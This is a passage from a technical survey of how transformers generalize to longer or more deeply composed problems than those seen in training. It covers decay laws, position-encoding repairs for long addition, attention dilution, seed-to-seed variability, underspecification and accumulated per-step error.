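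Checking both the parts of a problem and the whole is relevant to safety testing because a model can pass on every part and still fail on the whole. For example, a request may contain several pieces that are harmful only in combination.

### A steep fall that follows a regular law

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) measured depth more strictly. They trained small transformers on an artificial world of 1,024 places connected by moves. In this world, as on an open field, going forward and then right leads to the same place as going right and then forward. The transformers saw only examples of moves and were never given this rule.

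Suppose the training data show that going forward from place 1 leads to place 0, going right from 0 leads to 2, and going right from 1 leads to 3. Because the order of moves doesn't matter, going forward from 3 must lead to 2. That missing move has a proof depth of 1, since it follows directly from moves in the training data. A missing move that can't be worked out without first working out this one has a proof depth of 2, and so on. The researchers withheld moves with depths from 1 to 8 and tested whether the model could supply them without writing any steps.

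Results depended heavily on whether the training paths showed the intermediate places. When they showed every place, models learned the observed moves perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing ones, at any depth. When the paths hid the intermediate places, so that models had to combine moves internally, the models recovered many of the missing moves. The following results are for paths of two moves.

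| Proof depth | Moves recovered | Constant decay at a rate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 49% | 38% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | No better than chance | 2% |

The right-hand column comes from a simple formula for geometric decay:

$$a_d = a_1 \, r^{\,d-1}$$

Here $a_d$ is the accuracy at depth $d$, and $r$ is the fraction of the accuracy that survives each additional round of inference. Detkov and Thomson estimate $r$ at 0.4, give or take 0.1. The fit is rough, since the measured accuracy at depth 2 is 11 percentage points above the formula's value, but the formula describes the fall from 95% to almost nothing without a threshold.

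Whether this counts as a cliff depends on how many depths an evaluator has tested, because the steep fall is surprising at first but becomes predictable within two or three measurements. An evaluator who knew only that the model scored 100% on the training moves and 95% at depth 1 might forecast about 90% at depth 2, and would be badly wrong. An evaluator with results for depths 1 and 2 could assume a constant ratio and forecast 25% at depth 3, where the true figure was 15%. An evaluator who also had the depth 3 result could use the ratio between the last two results to forecast about 5% at depth 4, which is what the researchers measured.

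The law does not hold for every model. With training paths of three moves, accuracy at depth 2 rose to about 92%, and at greater depths it levelled off near 10% instead of shrinking towards zero. With paths of four moves, it levelled off near 20%. Longer paths made the model more accurate at greater depths but also changed the shape of the decline, so an evaluator could not assume that a decay rate measured under one training method would apply to another.

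Deeper inferences also appeared later in training. In the models trained on paths of four moves, accuracy reached half its final level after 26,000 training steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. The models rarely got a missing move right before they could supply the other moves it depended on. Stopping training early could therefore leave a model that makes immediate inferences well but almost never makes deeper ones.

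Detkov and Thomson begin by observing that a language model may follow safety instructions in one context and not in another. But their experiments concern moves and factual relations, and do not test whether instructions carry over in the same way.

### Scale, variety and meta-learning

Six years after their first SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni reported a success in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a network on a constantly changing stream of small tasks, each of which required combining known parts in new ways. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model is trained to learn new tasks instead of mastering one. Of the seven models they compared with people, only theirs had both the consistency and the flexibility of human generalization. The training method also improved results on several benchmarks. The network had a standard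 design, so the earlier failures cannot be inevitable in neural networks.

The result provides less evidence about chains of reasoning longer than those in training, because its central claim concerns new combinations of known components. The method also trains the model directly to make such combinations. A language model that learns mainly by predicting ordinary text might acquire the same skill, but this experiment does not show that it would.

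Evidence on whether scale helps is mixed. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) state the optimistic case in their title, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Pruthi and colleagues group this paper with studies in which success depends on the training data covering each part in each position, with enough variety in the combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and diversity of data for image models separately and found that the improvement came from diversity. Large image models pretrained on broad data did better than chance on new combinations but were still imperfect.

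Increasing a model's size alone has often helped little. Kim and Linzen's transformer did no better on *COGS* with five times as many parameters. Detkov and Thomson's model remained at chance when they enlarged it from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters with the intermediate places visible, while hiding those places raised accuracy above 90%. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes work by Qiu and colleagues on translating sentences into formal representations, in which fine-tuned models did no better as they grew, and sometimes did worse. Models given examples in the prompt did improve with size, although smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. Anil and colleagues saw a similar contrast between fine-tuning and prompting on longer problems.

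These findings are compatible if additional data helps mainly by supplying new combinations. That would also explain why a few dozen varied examples of "jump" helped the networks trained on SCAN so much. A large language model has seen far more combinations than any network in these experiments, so it should be better at recombining familiar parts. It is harder to infer how much better it will be at longer chains, because training data with a wide variety of short chains may still lack long ones.

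Pruthi and colleagues also varied coverage gradually, making some functions common in certain positions during training but rare in those positions in the test. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the mismatch grew, including in models that wrote out every step. A developer who knew a deployed model's training data in detail might be able to measure that mismatch and predict where the model would fail.

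## Repairs, and what they reveal about the cause

Researchers have proposed several causes for failures on longer inputs: positions that never occurred in training, attention that weakens as the input grows, too few steps of computation, and missing examples. Each explanation suggests a repair, so trying the repair tests the explanation. For example, if a model trained on every position still fails on long sums, unfamiliar positions cannot be the whole cause. A successful repair is harder to interpret, because it may work around the original cause without removing it.

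### Unfamiliar positions

The simplest repair is to leave out the position encoding, since chatbot-style models can recover some information about token order without it. For example, if a layer spreads its attention evenly over every token up to the current one, the start-of-text marker gets half the weight at the second token, a third at the third and a quarter at the fourth, so its weight indicates the position.

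*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compares transformers with different position encodings, or none, on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. For most tasks, the models trained on lengths of up to 20 and were tested on lengths of up to 40. Nearly all of them were perfect or close to it within the training range. On longer problems, models without a position encoding ranked best on average, just ahead of those with one type of relative encoding. Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, did only slightly better than absolute encoding. The main comparison uses average ranks, so it shows which design did best but not how well any of them did.

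Leaving out the position encoding worked less well in other studies. *Position Coupling*, by Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), reports that models without one did not extend addition well beyond 30 digits. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter language model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Leaving out the encoding reduced the loss of accuracy on longer text, but the model still predicted longer text less well than text of the length it was trained on.

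Another repair keeps the encoding but trains the model on large position numbers. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) drew position numbers at random from 1 to 2,048 and sorted them. The tokens of a five-symbol string might get the positions 37, 402, 911, 1,300 and 1,999 instead of 1 to 5. The order stays correct, but the exact numbers carry no information. Over many training steps, this covers the whole range of numbers without using any long strings.

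Ruoss and colleagues used the benchmark of 15 tasks from *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, again training on sequences of up to 40 symbols and testing on sequences of 41 to 500. The table shows their results for relative encoding. Each score is the best of 30 runs, with ten random seeds at each of three learning rates.

| Task | Chance | Ordinary positions | Randomized positions |
|---|---|---|---|
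| Fill the gap in a repeated string | 50% | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse string | 50% | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate string | 50% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Binary addition | 50% | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Parity | 50% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Bucket sort | 20% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

Unfamiliar positions therefore explain most of the failure on reversing a string and almost none of the failure on parity. The parity result fits Anil and colleagues' finding that parity models failed on unfamiliar numbers of 1s even when every string had the same length. Addition falls between the two, so its failure must also have another cause.

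The method requires developers to know the longest input in advance so they can choose a range of position numbers that covers it. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replace the whole numbers with random continuous values and report better results on longer inputs and on tests of common sense.

### Matching the digits of long numbers

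To add two numbers, a model has to find the digits that belong in the same column. The longer the numbers, the farther apart these digits are. Some repairs use the text itself to show which digits belong together. The table shows the sum 42 + 39 = 81 in four formats.

| Format | Sum |
|---|---|
| Usual order | 42 + 39 = 81 |
| Reversed digits | 24 + 93 = 18 |
| Index hints | a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 |
| Reversed digits with index hints | a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8 |

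With the digits reversed, the model can write the 1 first and then add the carry to 4 + 3. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used index hints, which label digits in the same column with the same letter. The model can then look for a matching letter instead of working out a distance. The first letter varies at random during training, so the model also sees later letters.

Hints have a cost. They double the length of the text, which can quadruple training time and memory use, and the model also has to write the correct letters in its answer. (They were also part of Zhou, Alon and colleagues' unreliable 100-digit recipe.)

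McLeish and colleagues put each digit's column into the position encoding. Their method, called Abacus embeddings, gives digits in the same column the same position vector. The numbers are written in reverse, so the units digit always comes first and the model's position encoding can number the columns by counting from there. During training, the count starts from a random number between 1 and 100, so the digits of 123 might get positions 57, 58 and 59. During testing, it always starts from 1. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best models got about 99% of 100-digit sums exactly right.

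The position at which these models stop working depends on the range of starting numbers. If the count can start as high as $k$ and the longest training number has $D$ digits, the highest position that training can reach is

$$p_{\max} = k + D - 1$$

With a $k$ of 101 and 20-digit numbers, the limit is 120 digits. Five models trained this way scored at least 95% on sums of up to 120 digits. McLeish and colleagues varied $k$ from 25 to 100 and found that models with a larger $k$ extrapolated further. Accuracy can drop for numbers just short of the limit, because training seldom uses the highest positions. With a $k$ of 175 and numbers of up to 40 digits, position 214 occurs only when the count starts at 175 and a number has all 40 digits. This failure is unusually easy to predict, because anyone who knows $k$ and the maximum training length can calculate the limit without testing the model.

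Cho and colleagues independently developed a similar method. To add 653 and 49, they pad the shorter number with a zero and reverse only the answer, which gives 653 + 049 = 2070. They then assign the positions as follows, counting from 6 in this example.

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

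The three units digits, 3, 9 and 2, all have position 8. Single-layer models learned to add numbers far longer than those in training. Cho and colleagues counted a length as a success if the median exact-match score at that length was above 95%.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest successful sums |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |

The encoding allowed at most 200 digits in these experiments, so the last result is a lower bound. Cho and colleagues also used 200-digit sums to choose which version of each model to keep from its training run. The models never trained on those sums, but a developer without problems so far beyond the training range might have kept a worse version.

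In one of their comparisons, they trained models with ordinary position numbers that started from a random point, so that training covered every position used in the test. These models still did not add longer numbers well, so they also needed a way to match the digits that belonged together. That would explain why randomized positions had raised accuracy on binary addition only from 54.3% to 64.5%.

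Adding layers did not help. Models with one to five layers did about equally well after training on 30 digits, and those with six did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn shortcuts that work only within the training range.

These repairs can help with one kind of length but not another. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each, using either Abacus embeddings or FIRE, a relative encoding in which the model learns how much distance should matter. Models with Abacus embeddings were more accurate than those with FIRE when the test numbers had up to 30 digits (68.6% against 55.3%), but less accurate when the lists had up to 30 numbers (9.7% against 21.4%).

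### Attention that spreads out

Some failures have nothing to do with position. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention has to spread out as inputs grow. Because the softmax weights always add up to one, each new item takes some weight from the others. A trained model's attention scores also have fixed upper and lower limits, because its vocabulary is finite and its parameters no longer change. For $n$ items, no weight $\alpha$ can exceed

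$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and $\theta$ is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature puts more weight on the highest scores. The limit approaches zero as $n$ grows, however large the gap is.

Veličković and colleagues measured these gaps in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, on a text of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was about 5.8. In the best case for a gap of that size, one item scores 5.8 more than all the others. That item gets 96% of the attention weight among 16 items, 24% among 1,024 and 2% among 16,384. But the largest gap was 32.7, which by the same arithmetic could keep attention on one item among a trillion. The proof shows that attention must eventually spread out, but for some parts of a model this may happen only at lengths nobody will ever use.

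Veličković and colleagues trained small models to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 97.1% at 32, 94.3% at 64 and 89.7% at 128, so the error rate roughly doubled each time the set size did. The error rate reached 46.2% at 1,024 items. Someone with the first few scores could have predicted the next ones quite well.

The repair lowers the temperature when the attention weights are too evenly spread, which sharpens attention without further training. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say that their proof still applies to it.

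A related problem affects the output of attention, which is a weighted average. Averages over more items vary less, just as the average of a thousand dice rolls is nearly always close to 3.5. The later parts of the model have learned to work with outputs that differ clearly between inputs. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found this loss of variance in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model from Meta. For random tokens without position information, the standard deviation of the output fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the length of the input, so quadrupling the length roughly halved it.

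Li and colleagues' repair is layer normalization, which rescales each output vector to a standard mean and spread. Transformers already use this operation elsewhere, but not usually at this point. The researchers trained small models on inputs of up to 16 items. The tasks didn't depend on order and the models had no position encodings, so unfamiliar positions could not affect the results. The table gives accuracy at finding the largest item, averaged over 100 random seeds.

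| Items | No repair | Layer normalization | Adjusted temperature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 128 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.4% |

The repairs help, which supports the explanation, but most of the decline remains. Li and colleagues say that normalization reduces the change in attention outputs but does not eliminate it.

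Even without repair, these models scored 96.8% at eight times their training length. The spreading of attention is therefore unlikely to explain why an adder works at five digits and collapses at six. It fits gradual declines better, such as the one Delétang and colleagues traced to averaging in the task of moving around a ring.

Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What's Missing*, show that a model can keep giving correct answers while its margin for error shrinks. In their task, the model reads a list of different tokens and has to give equal probability to every token that isn't in the list. They analysed a simple one-layer model that pays equal attention to the whole list. Suppose that, for lists of one and two tokens, it scores every absent token above every listed one by more than some margin $C$. If the scores also meet a condition of balance, the model is correct on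 longer lists too, but the guaranteed margin for $s$ tokens is only

$$\frac{2C}{s}$$

At 20 tokens, the guaranteed margin is a tenth of what it was at two. As in the ring task, this decline would not show up in accuracy at first.

Applying these repairs to large models takes more work. Veličković and colleagues could not simply add their temperature rule to Gemma 2B, a smaller model in the same family, because the model splits many numbers into several tokens and needs to attend to more than one of them. When they fine-tuned the model with the rule in place, it did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. Some of the exceptions, including two sorting tasks, took up much of the model's input.

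### Too few steps of computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it writes each token. A longer problem may need more, and a scratchpad can provide them by letting the model write out intermediate steps over many tokens. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested many scratchpad formats on mathematical and reasoning tasks, with every position encoding they compared, and found that scratchpads improved length generalization only for addition.

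Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a scratchpad that relies mainly on copying. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each line of the scratchpad similarly repeats the previous line with a few small changes. Their model would work out 4324 + 139 like this:

| Scratchpad line | Calculation |
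|---|---|
| 4324+139 | The original problem |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, with nothing to carry |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | Only the 4 is left |
| 4463 | The answer |

Letters mark the digits that the model is adding, with a for 0, b for 1 and so on. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far. On the next line, the model drops the marked digits and marks the next pair.

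This works only if the model can copy long lines accurately, so Hou and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi, a position encoding that had already worked well for copying. In Hard-ALiBi, some attention heads (the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) attend only to the last few tokens. The others can attend to the whole context but have no position information.

After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model scored 98% on 100-digit sums and 97% on multiplying 100-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers. Models that answered directly, or used the same scratchpad with other encodings, did not generalize to sums as long. Writing out more steps was therefore not enough; the model also needed a reliable way to copy from one step to the next.

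Hou and colleagues also limited the model during testing to the latest 500 tokens, the same number as in training. Although the lines were up to twice as long as before, the model's attention never had to spread over more tokens at once. The method helps the model handle longer lines partly by keeping each step close to the conditions of training.

The method's results on longer sums varied considerably between random seeds, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that performance sometimes falls on inputs only slightly longer than those in training. They also trained models to carry out single steps of randomly generated Turing machines. These models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer than in training, but running a whole program takes many steps, over which errors could accumulate.

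Looped transformers pass their vectors through the same layers several times, which provides more computation without a scratchpad or more parameters. McLeish and colleagues combined Abacus embeddings with a block of eight layers that ran twice, and fed the original input back in along the way. Average accuracy on sums beyond the training range, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%.

McLeish and colleagues used the same number of repetitions for short and long sums, so the improvement may not mean that the models had been short of computing steps. The looped model with eight layers also made half as many errors as a comparable model with sixteen separate layers, although both applied sixteen layers in total. The benefit probably came from reusing the same layers, which may encourage a model to learn one rule and apply it repeatedly. On the sorting task, looping helped models find the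 smallest number in an unfamiliar list, raising accuracy from 49.7% to 68.5%, but made them worse at sorting the whole list.

### Training on longer examples

The most direct repair is to add longer problems to the training data. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit ones and added a few examples with 35-digit numbers. According to Hou and colleagues, the models could then multiply other 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones. The shorter problems had evidently taught them much of what they needed, because a few examples could hardly have taught multiplication from scratch.

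Hou and colleagues do not count this as length generalization, since the training data included problems of the test length. By that standard, the added examples only extend the training range, and the result doesn't show how well the model performs beyond 35 digits. The result is still encouraging for developers, because extending the range may take far less data than covering it evenly, provided that someone can produce correct examples at the new length.

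The extra length can also come from a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained models on short examples of one task together with longer examples of a related one. The models could then handle longer examples of the first task. This still requires long training examples, and a developer has to know which tasks are similar enough for it to work.

A model can also produce the longer examples itself. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems slightly harder than those in training, then trained the models on their own answers. Repeating this extended addition from 10 digits to 100. The method needs a model that is still mostly right just beyond its training range, or a good way to discard wrong answers. It would do little for an adder that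 gets only 2% of six-digit sums right, unless another repair first made accuracy decline more gradually with length.

Training on longer examples is also the easiest repair to apply to assistants, and OpenAI's training on long task runs takes the same approach.

### What the repairs have in common

The repairs differ in what a developer needs to know or provide.

| Repair | Knowledge of the task's structure | Longer training examples | Effect in these experiments |
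|---|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | Not needed | Not needed | Smaller losses on many tasks |
| Randomized positions | Not needed | Not needed | Large gains on some tasks, almost none on parity |
| Abacus embeddings, position coupling | Needed | Not needed | Addition works up to a limit set by the encoding |
| Layer normalization, adjusted temperature | Not needed | Not needed | A slightly slower decline |
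| Turing Programs | Needed for every step | Not needed | Addition works at twice the training length |
| A few longer examples | Not needed | Needed | Multiplication works at the added length |

Among repairs that did not add longer training examples, those that supplied part of the solution improved addition the most. Abacus embeddings and position coupling mark which digits belong together, and a Turing Program writes out the whole procedure. General repairs such as layer normalization apply to more tasks but had smaller effects. Randomized positions are a partial exception, because they carry no information about the task but made string reversal work at many times the training length.

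None of these experiments showed that a cliff had disappeared. Abacus embeddings moved it to a length a developer can calculate, and position coupling succeeded up to the longest sums the encoding allowed. Models that passed at 100 or 200 digits could still fail at greater lengths, for the same reason or a new one.

The successes show that many of the original models were capable of addition, and that they often failed on long sums because they couldn't find the right digits. A one-layer transformer can add 200-digit numbers after training on 30-digit ones if its encoding lines up the digits. Developers could fix the alignment problem because they know the rules of addition exactly. Nobody can write down an equally exact procedure for refusing harmful requests, so if refusals weakened in long conversations, developers would have to rely mostly on general repairs and longer training examples.

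## Repeated training runs that test alike and extrapolate differently

Some fixes for long addition worked in one training run and failed in another, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. So it is unclear whether a good score inside the training range predicts anything about behaviour outside it.

Zhou and colleagues studied this by training a transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million addition problems, using numbers of 1 to 40 digits. They combined FIRE, randomized positions, reversed digits and index hints. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit problems exactly right.

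All ten runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. After 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps, every run had a training error close to zero, and every finished model was perfect on new sums within the training range. On longer sums, scores varied widely, and at 100 digits two models scored close to zero. Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, combining three sets of initial weights with five orderings of the data. Results varied with the order of the data even when the initial weights were the same. Some sets of weights did about equally well in any order, but nobody knows how to recognize such weights before training.

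Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training. With some position encodings, it rose suddenly while accuracy within the training range, already near perfect, did not change.

Larger models were no more consistent. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million. Stronger weight decay slightly raised the chance of a good run. Longer training examples helped far more. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate, while those trained on up to 20 digits extrapolated to 25, those trained on up to 30 to 45, and those trained on up to 40 to 100. These figures come from the best runs.

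Excluding the two runs that scored near zero, over 90% of the wrong answers on 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit. These mistakes were spread fairly evenly along the number and were about as common with a carry as without one, so carrying was not the main difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that they may be the same kind of scattered error that Liu and colleagues found in their memory task. Models with other position encodings failed more systematically, misjudging where the sum began or ended and stopping too soon.

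In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai and colleagues found similar instability in models trained on short sums together with longer examples of related tasks. Across five runs on identical data, accuracy was stable on sums of up to 16 digits, which the training data covered, and low beyond 32 digits, which no task covered. Between those lengths, where only the related tasks supplied examples, accuracy varied greatly from run to run. The seed therefore mattered most at lengths where success was possible but the training data did not guarantee it.

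Recurrent models also vary between training runs. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), one design averaged 77% across three seeds at length 80, twice the ordinary validation length, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

### High and low clusters

Ten runs are too few to show how the scores are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models of each size on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit addition. They also trained 250 models of each size to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. An average score of 50% could therefore come from a group in which almost no model scored near 50%.

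The clusters could explain some emergent abilities, the sudden gains that appear as models get larger. Researchers usually train one model of each size. If the smaller model happens to land in the low cluster and the next larger one in the high cluster, the graph shows a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a jump or a steady rise from the same experiment by choosing different seeds.

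If every run scores either 5% or 90%, and a larger model raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with model size. The one exception was that the smallest models never extrapolated, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Even at those sizes, most runs still failed.

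As the counting models became wider, their average score on long sequences fell before it rose again. It fell because runs became less likely to succeed, even though the average among successful runs kept improving. One-layer counting models were near-perfect on sequences of 30 numbers, but all of them failed at 60, regardless of width.

Exact match could have created the two clusters artificially, by turning small differences into passes and failures. To check this, Zhao and colleagues used a score without a pass mark:

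$$\mathrm{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_{i} L\big(f(x_{0 \ldots i-1}), x_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the set of test sequences, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The formula takes the loss on the worst-predicted token in each sequence and averages it over the test set. Zhao and colleagues chose this score because errors are rare, and averaging over every token would hide them. It is still strict, because one bad token determines the result for a whole sequence. The clusters remained under this score, most clearly at sizes where successes and failures were more evenly balanced.

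Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this using Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs scored near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, every run scored around 25% or above. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format, so this experiment provides little evidence about reasoning.

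Their grammar experiment is more relevant to extrapolation. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into the incorrect question "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

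When trained on one data mixture, three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time. A test on sentences like those in training could not have identified these few models, because both rules give correct answers on such sentences.

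### Attention patterns learned by chance

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it gains a skill. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, and compared ten runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The skills were simple, such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list.

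Each skill appeared suddenly, at a point in training that varied with the seed. Larger models learned the skills earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did.

To find the cause, the researchers took the saved copy from just before a skill appeared and gave some of its attention heads the attention weights from the next copy. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. When the skill was repeating a string, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the text the model should copy. Before the jump, both had spread their attention roughly evenly.

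Artificial tasks with a known correct pattern supported this explanation. In one of them, the model had to predict the next state of a row of cells, each of which depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. With 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers biased attention towards the right cells. The difficulty was in finding the few relevant cells, since the calculation itself was easy.

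This could explain why equally good adders extrapolate differently. In some runs, the model may learn an attention pattern that matches digits at any length, while in others it learns a substitute that works only up to 40 digits. That would fit the success of encodings that match the digits for the model. But Baherwani and colleagues did not test inputs longer than those in training, so this explanation is a conjecture. They also note that their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills were elementary. Even within one task, the skill could appear at different times for different examples.

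### Underspecification

Researchers had described the general problem before these experiments. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On new sentences like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

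The researchers then tested pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Scores ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so most copies were relying on a misleading shortcut, which was to treat one sentence as implying another if both contained the same words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these 100 models by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that did better had weights in separate regions, each with low training error.

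D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently elsewhere, nothing in the process selects for the right one.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at the rate

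$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2. The early data cannot distinguish these two cases. According to the standard equations, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. A forecaster who fitted the early data perfectly could still be wrong by a factor of six.

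D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in practical systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones.

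They distinguish this from failures caused by a mismatch between the training data and the real task. Such a mismatch alone should give identically trained models the same defects. Comparing seeds also helps explain failures of length generalization. When every seed fails at the same point, as with the one-layer counters, another training run is unlikely to help, and the developer has to change the design or the data. When some seeds succeed, the design can solve the problem, but training does not reliably produce the solution.

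In-range scores can help rank models of different sizes even when they fail to rank two runs of the same model. D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that image models trained at larger scale do better on both ordinary and distorted images.

The task can also predict whether a run will extrapolate well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports results for transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500, using only runs that were perfect within the training range. Accuracy stayed high on tasks that C-RASP can express and fell consistently on the others. Each task's accuracy is an average over the five best of these runs, so the results show that the pattern holds across good runs, but not how often an ordinary run would extrapolate well.

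### Differences between runs and cliffs within one model

Wide variation between models at one length does not show that any of them fails abruptly. Ten models that all decline gradually, but at different rates, could still score very differently at 100 digits. Zhao and colleagues tested addition at 40 digits, so their two clusters show which models had failed by that length but not how suddenly each one failed.

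Averages can also hide abrupt failures. Suppose ten models are each perfect up to a certain length and always wrong beyond it, with limits of 50, 60, 70 and so on up to 140 digits. Their average score declines steadily, by ten percentage points for every ten extra digits.

A developer normally releases only one of the models that a training process could have produced, so tests of an earlier run, even one with the same design and data, may poorly predict how the released model handles long inputs. Training several models and keeping the one that does best on longer problems can help, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, but only if the developer has test problems of that length.

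## How much of the cliff comes from scoring and accumulated error

A model that is equally reliable at every step will still fail most problems if they are long enough, because exact-match scoring requires every step to be right. Some steep falls in test scores could therefore come from a small, steady error rate, without any change in reliability at the edge of the training range. In small experiments, researchers can often check this with simple arithmetic. Evidence from large deployed models is harder to interpret.

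### Success over many steps

Per-step accuracy, $p$, is the probability that a model gets a step right when it got all the earlier ones right. If $p$ is the same at every step, the probability of two correct steps in a row is $p \times p$, and the probability of $n$ correct steps is

$$P(n) = p^n$$

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length that the model completes with that probability:

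$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

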